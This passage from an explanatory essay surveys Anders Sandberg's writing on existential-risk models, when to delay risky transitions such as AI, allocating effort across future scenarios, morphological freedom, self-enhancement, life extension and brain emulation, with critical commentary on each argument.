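Thorstad had criticised an earlier draft for treating consumption as the source of danger, when the main worries are about technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. In the later version, technology drives the hazard. He also objected that the result depends on governments spending the right amount on safety, when each country would rather leave the cost to others. This objection is harder to answer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the pessimistic case, in which the hazard keeps rising as consumption grows and extinction is inevitable.

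### Should we put off a risky transition?

A transition risk is a one-off risk of moving from one situation to another. It multiplies the survival curve by w, the chance of surviving the transition. Sandberg describes w as the weight of a spike in the hazard, but a spike of weight w would multiply survival by e^(−w). He concludes that transition risks matter less if they leave state risks unchanged, and that we may want to put them off indefinitely.

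Delaying such a transition gives us more time before it but doesn't change the chance of surviving to any date after it. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and a 10 per cent chance that the transition kills everyone, humanity's life expectancy is 900 years if the transition happens now, 939 if it happens after 500 years and 1,000 if it never happens.

Sandberg makes an exception for a transition that lowers state risk. He thinks we should want it early, as long as haste doesn't make it more dangerous. Suppose the same transition would cut the hazard to 0.01 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving for 1,000 years is then 37 per cent if it never makes the transition, 52 per cent if it waits 500 years and 81 per cent if it goes ahead at once. The exception can therefore easily matter more than the rule. Many people hope that AI will be such a transition.

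But people usually want to delay because they expect to make the transition safer. If the 10 per cent risk shrinks by 2 per cent of its value each year, it is best to wait about 42 years, when the risk is down to 4.3 per cent. The chance of surviving a thousand years then rises to 83 per cent. If the risk shrinks by only half a per cent of its value each year, any delay lowers that chance.

The general rule is to stop waiting when the chance of getting through the transition is growing no faster than the hazard it would remove. Binder derived a version of this rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

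In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. Their main state risk is dying of ordinary causes, which is far more likely than extinction under any plausible background risk. If superintelligence would extend their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, they would gain on average even if launching it carried a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years. Because the calculation leaves out future generations, it can't show what would be best for the survival of the species.

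AI may also bring a state risk of its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a powerful model is dangerous for every month it is in use, and that each advance to a stronger model adds a further risk. Slowing down prolongs the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, so it helps only if researchers use the time to make models safer. In the paper's main scenario, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the lab does safety research first and then follows the same development path some months late, the chance falls to 8 per cent. This holds even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, though nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

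Speed can also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if doubling the pace of development exactly doubles the hazard per year, the total risk stays the same, because each stage lasts half as long. If the hazard more than doubles, the total risk rises. Even so, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the revised version of their paper, they find that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero. They write that this holds "as long as there is any state risk at all" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). Their growth rate covers technology as a whole, so the finding is compatible with slowing AI in particular.

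### The principle of maximal awkwardness

All these calculations need numbers that nobody has for AI. *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, also from 2017, gives Sandberg's advice for designing under that kind of uncertainty. He was responding to one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which are guidelines for developing AI. Under this principle, we should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of what AI will be able to do, because experts disagree.

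Sandberg derives a broader rule from this, which is to design for the most awkward possibility. Someone designing a code should assume that the enemy is clever and well equipped, and someone testing a new explosive should stand as far away as possible. In most projects the awkward possibility is that nothing works, so pessimism about technology seems cautious. For safety, however, the cautious choice is to assume that AI will succeed radically and soon, because that is the most awkward outcome.

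His reason is that preparing for powerful AI that never arrives wastes some effort, while failing to prepare for AI that does arrive could be disastrous. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly told Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, that if the worst-case assumption is wrong, "we will still be in great shape". Dan Weld, another computer scientist, agreed with the principle but worried that it would distract people from nearer problems, such as job losses and terrorists who use AI. Sandberg's argument doesn't depend on AI causing extinction, however. He also mentions automated identity theft and hedge funds that outsmart human traders.

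Sandberg accepts that some risks are improbable enough for rational people to ignore, but only if they have good reasons to think the risks are that improbable. Uncertainty is not such a reason. The low estimate for natural extinction is supported by the long record of past catastrophes and by how long other mammal species have lasted. There is no such record for advanced AI. Toby Ord makes a related point in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), where he lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among 14 common mistakes.

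Sandberg needs a threshold for which risks can be ignored, but he gives none. He describes the principle as based on potential loss, not probability, but ignoring some risks requires judging how probable they are. The obvious fix is to compare expected losses. A precaution that costs a millionth of the damage it would prevent is worth taking if the damage has more than a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The principle is also little help when every option could end in disaster. If AI might kill everyone but might also remove other dangers, both going ahead and holding back could be disastrous mistakes, so we would still have to compare the hazards.

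The principle also rules out relying on very capable AI as the remedy. Sandberg suggests that problem-solving systems may be unable to keep more than seven things in working memory, or that manipulating people may be too hard for them. A plan to have one smart system monitor another might then fail because the monitor isn't smart enough. Designers should therefore plan for dangerous AI to be strong, without counting on strong AI to help them.

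Sandberg also remarks that wild dreams about AI "rarely, if ever, come true". He was commenting on the field's history up to 2017, and the remark is out of date. By July 2026 Ord was discussing how AI had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and in November Gan reported using Anthropic's model Claude to derive and check the algebra of the pacing model and to write its simulation code.

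### Dividing effort between possible futures

Weld's worry about distraction is about how to divide limited attention. Sandberg modelled this problem in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, after Robin Hanson defended his work on emulated minds. Hanson estimated that perhaps 100 times as many people were working on standard AI as on emulations, though standard AI was probably not 100 times as likely. He argued that attention should be spread more evenly than the probabilities, because the first people to study a scenario make the fastest progress.

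In Sandberg's model, exactly one of N scenarios will come true. Scenario i has probability Pᵢ and receives a share aᵢ of the total effort. If it comes true, that effort is worth √aᵢ, so quadrupling the effort only doubles its value.

Expected value is highest when moving a little effort from one scenario to another makes no difference. This requires Pᵢ/√aᵢ to be the same for all of them, so the best effort is proportional to the square of the probability. For two scenarios with odds of 80:20, the results are:

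| Rule | Effort on the likelier scenario | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 50% | 0.707 |
| Proportional to probability | 80% | 0.805 |
| Proportional to probability squared | 94% | 0.825 |
| Everything on the likelier scenario | 100% | 0.800 |

The best plan therefore divides effort less evenly than the probabilities, the opposite of what Hanson recommended. Sandberg admits that this doesn't fit his own intuitions either. If standard AI were ten times as likely as emulation, and people knew this, a hundredfold difference in effort would be optimal.

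But people don't know the probabilities. If their estimates are pure noise, splitting effort equally is best. With two scenarios, an equal split is worth 0.707, while an 80:20 split based on a random guess is worth 0.671 on average.

To model partial knowledge, Sandberg mixed the true probabilities, with weight β, and random noise, with weight 1 − β. He made effort proportional to the resulting estimate raised to a power α, and found in simulations that the best α was about 4β. This rule fails at full knowledge (β = 1), where it gives 4 but the exact answer is 2. It does work at β = ½, because when truth and noise have equal weight and come from the same distribution, the true probability on average equals the estimate, so the best α is again 2.

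Researchers could also spend some of their effort on improving the estimates, but Sandberg found this surprisingly inefficient. With 100 scenarios and random probabilities, dividing effort equally gives a value of 0.10, and the best division under full knowledge gives about 0.14. The value of the remaining work is proportional to the square root of the effort left for it, so even perfect knowledge would be worth at most about half the total effort. With two scenarios, the limit is about a quarter. Sandberg's formula for the best α after learning contains a 2 where his own rule gives 16, but the general point still holds.

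Sandberg concludes that Hanson is right and that people should stop clustering so heavily on their favourite scenarios. The model supports this only if our estimates are poor. Under his rule, effort should be spread more evenly than the estimated probabilities when β is below about a quarter, meaning that the estimates are at least three-quarters noise. That may well be true of the far future, but it is an assumption that the model doesn't establish.

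The best allocation of effort also depends on the assumption of square-root returns. If returns are logarithmic instead, effort should be exactly proportional to the scenarios' known probabilities. A more even spread is best only if returns diminish even faster, for instance because a scenario soon runs out of useful questions. Hanson's remark about early progress suggests that they do, and the square root may overstate the returns to large research programmes.

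The better argument for spreading effort is that it sacrifices little of the possible benefit. In the 80:20 example, proportional effort achieves 98 per cent of the best possible result, and even equal effort achieves 86 per cent. Ord recommends spreading effort across AI timelines in a similar way. His own 80 per cent range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from about three years to more than 100, and he wants somebody to prepare for each plausible date, though each person can specialise. A five-year project might lose half its expected value because AI could arrive first, but it would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good.

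Sandberg's model treats every scenario as equally important, which fits poorly with his concern for unequal losses. If scenario i has probability Pᵢ and matters Vᵢ times as much as a standard case, the best amount of effort to spend on it when the probabilities are known becomes proportional to (PᵢVᵢ)². A scenario that is a tenth as likely as another but ten times as important then deserves the same effort.

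## Human enhancement and brain emulation

Sandberg was writing about changing human beings years before he joined FHI. Human enhancement usually means using technology to improve a capacity a person already has, as the mathematician Paul Erdős did when he took amphetamines to work on problems. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* (2017), a chapter in a French book on prostheses, Sandberg distinguishes this from extension, which adds an ability people never had. Todd Huffman, for example, implanted a magnet in his fingertip and could then feel the fields around motors and live cables. Transhumanists generally welcome both. Sandberg defends them by appealing to what he calls morphological freedom, the right to modify one's own body or leave it unmodified.

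### The argument for morphological freedom

Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* (2013) began as a conference talk in Berlin in June 2001, 13 years before Andart II existed. It derives the right from more familiar ones:

1. People have a right to life, without which their other rights would mean nothing.
2. They have a right to seek happiness, because a right to life is worth little if the life can't be a happy one.
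3. Both rights require freedom of action. People have to act to survive, and they disagree about what happiness is and how to reach it.
4. Freedom requires control of one's own body, since anyone who can threaten a person's body can make that person obey.
5. Some people can't be healthy or happy without changing their bodies, whether by taking antibiotics, dyeing their hair or changing sex. The rights to freedom and to one's body therefore include a right to change it.

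Sandberg adds that thinking depends on the brain, so freedom of thought extends to changes in the brain. The right is negative, meaning others must not interfere but don't have to help. Someone who wants green skin may have it, but can't demand that a doctor provide it. The argument covers only informed, consenting adults.

The fifth step is the hardest to defend. It supports changes that help people live freely and happily, but not changes that do the opposite. Sandberg accepts this in the 2017 chapter, where he discusses three foundations that the philosopher Patrick Hopkins proposed for the right. If the right rests on autonomy, it can't cover changes that destroy autonomy. If it rests on people's interests, it excludes permanently lowering one's own intelligence in nearly all cases. If it rests on human nature, and the core of that nature is the ability to change oneself, the only thing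 people must keep is that ability.

In 2001, Sandberg wrote that it is "never acceptable" to overrule morphological freedom, whatever the social circumstances. In *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, Sloat objects that an absolute freedom could endanger future generations. Her objection is strongest for genetic changes that children inherit, because the children can't consent. When Chinese researchers edited human embryos in 2015, Sandberg replied to similar worries on his blog. He wrote that ordinary reproduction also has unpredictable effects on descendants, so a possible harm matters only if it is serious and there is real reason to expect it. He thought this experiment gave such a reason, since the repair worked only about half the time and the method also altered untargeted DNA.

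### The right to refuse

Sandberg sees protection against forced change as possibly the most compelling reason to accept morphological freedom. He imagines a health official who could save money by curing every disabled person. Many would want the cure, but others have built their lives and self-image around their disability and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. Banning compulsory treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce those who refused as irresponsible and a waste of public money.

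Sandberg also has a political reason for combining the right to refuse treatments with the right to change oneself. He argues that people support bans on new treatments partly out of fear, which fades as the treatments become familiar. He predicts that people who want the treatments would keep supporting a right that covers both using and refusing them. He offers no evidence for this, and enthusiasts might equally lose patience with people whose refusal costs them money.

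Critics concerned with disability rights think a negative right is too weak. Dale Carrico, who took the term from Sandberg's essay, argues on the blog Amor Mundi (2006) that real consent requires trustworthy information and entitlements such as healthcare or a guaranteed income. Sandberg replies that this is mostly the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats about sharing resources. But his own example supports the critics, because if the official stops supporting everyone who declines the cure, the poorest have no real choice, even though nobody has interfered with their bodies. Sandberg himself wants legal protection against discrimination, which demands more of others than leaving people alone.

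Sandberg is more welcoming in *Limits of morphological freedom*, an Andart II post based on a later talk. He is "delighted" that others want to reshape society to help people transform themselves, but he worries about who would pay.

### Social pressure and unequal access

If most people enhance themselves, the rest may feel forced to follow. Sandberg replied in 2001 that societies that value diversity also value dissenters, and that a popular technology makes refusing it more distinctive. One of his examples, the telephone, doesn't help his case. People are free to live without a phone, but many would then find it hard to keep their jobs. A drug that let people work well on four hours' sleep could put similar pressure on colleagues who didn't want to take it.

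People may still be reluctant to change some traits. The 2017 chapter cites a survey in which students were less willing to change traits they considered central to who they were. Between 35 and 54 per cent would enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness.

Sandberg's answer to unequal access is that technology gets cheaper relative to wages and now spreads in much less than a human generation. In 2015 he acknowledged on the blog that while pills and gadgets fall quickly in price, some enhancements may be more like services, which don't. He expected democracies to subsidise those, as they do education. He also noted that being tall is useful mainly when others are shorter, so nobody would gain if everyone grew. People benefit from health and intelligence, however, even when everyone else has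 them.

### The case of Lepht Anonym

Lepht Anonym is a "biohacker" who implants home-made devices in her own body. She operates in her kitchen, without surgical painkillers. Magnets in her fingertips let her sense magnetic fields. According to Gizmodo's *Transcending the Human, DIY Style*, she also planned to implant a compass chip near her left knee, with electrodes for its output. She has been in hospital a few times. The New Atlantis called her blog "disturbing, fascinating".

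Sandberg discussed her in *DIY enhancement*, a post he wrote for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, probably in 2011. By then he accepted that harm to oneself or to others can limit morphological freedom. He saw little harm to others in her case. Her hospital visits cost taxpayers money, but he thought that complaint applied better to alcohol, motorbikes and many sports.

Sandberg proposed distinguishing enhancement from self-harm by asking whether the person would still go ahead if a medical professional could supervise or perform the operation with complete pain relief. Someone who wanted a new sense would welcome the offer, while someone who wanted pain or attention would have little reason to accept it. In his experience, people who operate on themselves try to reduce the pain and the risk.

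This test reveals motives, but people with good motives can still be badly wrong about the risks. Sandberg admits in the 2017 chapter that some people who have holes drilled in their skulls hoping to benefit would pass it. He also asks whether the experiment serves the person's own life projects and leaves room for a change of mind. He puts skull-drilling slightly on the wrong side of the line, because it is risky and may rest on a false theory. He finds the magnets acceptable and calls Lepht Anonym's work "a legitimate project of exploration", though he advises against doing it in a kitchen.

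The case for the knee implant is weaker. Gizmodo describes it as a much bigger project and probably a riskier one. When one of her existing implants stopped working, she compared the loss to going blind. Someone who has never had the extra sense can't easily judge in advance how bad losing it would be, and that loss makes going back harder.

### Ageing and death

In Sandberg's experience, few transhumanist ideas provoke a stronger reaction than life extension. In his post *Can you be a death positive transhumanist?*, he thinks this is because people build defences against the fear of death, and talk of living much longer threatens those defences.

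He does not promise immortality. We can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy, and Landauer's limit means it can power only a finite amount of thought. Accidents would kill people much sooner. If ageing stopped and everyone kept a one in 2,000 chance of dying each year, roughly a young adult's risk in a rich country, half would be dead within about 1,400 years.

Sandberg argues that the certainty of death is no reason to reject a longer life. Everyone dies once, so the badness of dying is part of every life, long or short, and can't make one better than another. Lives differ in how much good they contain. He would therefore extend life because it is worth living, and accept ending it if only misery lay ahead. If death gives life meaning, he writes, then presumably "divorce is what makes love meaningful". A more careful version of the claim is that people need a deadline to make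 them choose what matters, but a life of 1,400 years would still have one.

Sandberg argued on the blog in 2015 that anyone who wants to restrict life extension has to show that it would cause something worse than 100,000 deaths a day. He calculated that 100,000 bodies would form a heap 12.3 metres high and 68 metres across. A cone of that size allows about 0.15 cubic metres per body, roughly twice the volume of a person, which is a plausible allowance for gaps.

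### Who can have rights?

Boing Boing's *The Cyborg Bill of Rights v1.0* (2017) presents Rich MacKinnon's draft list of rights for people with technology in their bodies. The rights include freedom from disassembly, a share in the ownership of one's implants, and equality for any "legally recognized mutant". In his *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*, Sandberg argues that most of them follow from rights to life, liberty and property. He objects to the words "legally recognized" because he thinks a law against discrimination should apply whatever category the victim belongs to.

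Sandberg himself thinks any moral agent can have rights, whatever its body is made of, and that this would include brain emulations. It is harder to decide where one agent ends and another begins. If one cyborg gives another an arm, both remain the same individuals, but if she gives away part of her brain, the result may be two new individuals.

### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain's function in software. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Sandberg's outline of the process: scanning the brain's structure in detail and building a software model from the scan. The model's builders would need to know how the brain's parts work, but not necessarily how they produce a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole brain emulation* (2008) describes possible benefits ranging from testing theories in neuroscience to keeping backup copies of people.

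Brain mapping has advanced considerably since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of many of the neurons, which matters because wiring alone doesn't determine how a brain behaves. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample.

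Researchers are likely to emulate animals before people, and nobody knows whether an emulated mouse could suffer. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should treat an emulated animal with the same care as the original. A simulation's size is an unreliable guide to whether it matters morally. Spaun, which solves simple problems, has 2.5 million neurons. CyberChild has only 21 in each brain region, but Sandberg worried about it because it links many regions into something more like a whole organism.

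Sandberg argues that we don't understand consciousness well enough to rely on any theory of what can feel, including the theory that only living tissue can, which would make this care unnecessary. He also suspects that researchers find it convenient to assume their simulations feel nothing, because it saves them work and conflict.

### *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that brain emulation works and describes the kind of society that would follow. In his review on Andart II, Sandberg predicts that the book will become a classic, mainly because it contains so much to disagree with. His main complaint is that Hanson does too little to show that emulation is plausible. Many readers reject the idea at once, so the book will look to them like a set of conclusions drawn from an outrageous assumption. Sandberg thinks there are fairly strong arguments for the assumption,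 and that somebody needs to make them.

Sandberg is more interested in Hanson's method. Forecasters state what will happen and are usually wrong. Scenario planners write several stories that together cover much of what could happen. Hanson describes one future in great detail and tries to make its parts consistent. He chooses the most likely option when there clearly is one, and otherwise tends to choose the simplest to analyse.

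So much detail risks the conjunction fallacy, in which each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If every detail has an 80 per cent chance of being right given that the ones before it are right, a story with ten details has an 11 per cent chance of being entirely right. With 31 details, the chance is below one in a thousand.

Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of futures if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent overall. If the book is useless whenever the assumptions fail, these figures imply about a one in three chance that they hold. If it is still useful in 5 per cent of those futures, the implied chance is one in five. Either figure is high for a premise he hardly defends, which makes Sandberg's complaint more serious.

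Sandberg suggests using the scenario as a baseline and looking for the smallest change to its assumptions that would transform the outcome. For example, what would make individual lives precious in such a society, or make it change slowly?

### Workers who can be copied

Sandberg calls copyable workers "economic plutonium", and thinks they would have much the same effect whether they were brain emulations or AI. In a standard economic model, output is proportional to K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 per cent, because each worker can use only so many machines. If the workers are software, more computers also mean more workers, so doubling capital doubles output. If the economy could build as much capital in a year as it already had, it would double every year until it ran short of something it couldn't copy, such as energy or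 raw materials. Competition between copies would push wages down towards the cost of running another copy.

In his review, Sandberg also worries that such an economy could lose what humans value. The blogger Scott Alexander had described an "ascended economy", in which automated companies and on-demand software workers sustain each other. Bostrom had described futures in which competition eliminates everything that makes life worthwhile. An em that gave up play and friendship to work harder would win more contracts and pay for more copies of itself. After enough of this competition, the economy might consist of very productive minds that enjoyed nothing, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Sandberg thinks we lack good tools for analysing such a future, since economists mostly study the economy we have.

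Morphological freedom offers little protection here, because each of these minds freely makes a small change that benefits it. Sandberg had written on the blog in 2015 that individually rational steps can lead to an outcome nobody wants, and that existential risk can justify stopping some activities if there is no alternative. He still opposed stopping people from enhancing themselves, and hoped that societies would learn to restrain themselves better through reputation, upbringing and incentives. Those usually take years to work, which might be too slow in an economy that doubled every year.
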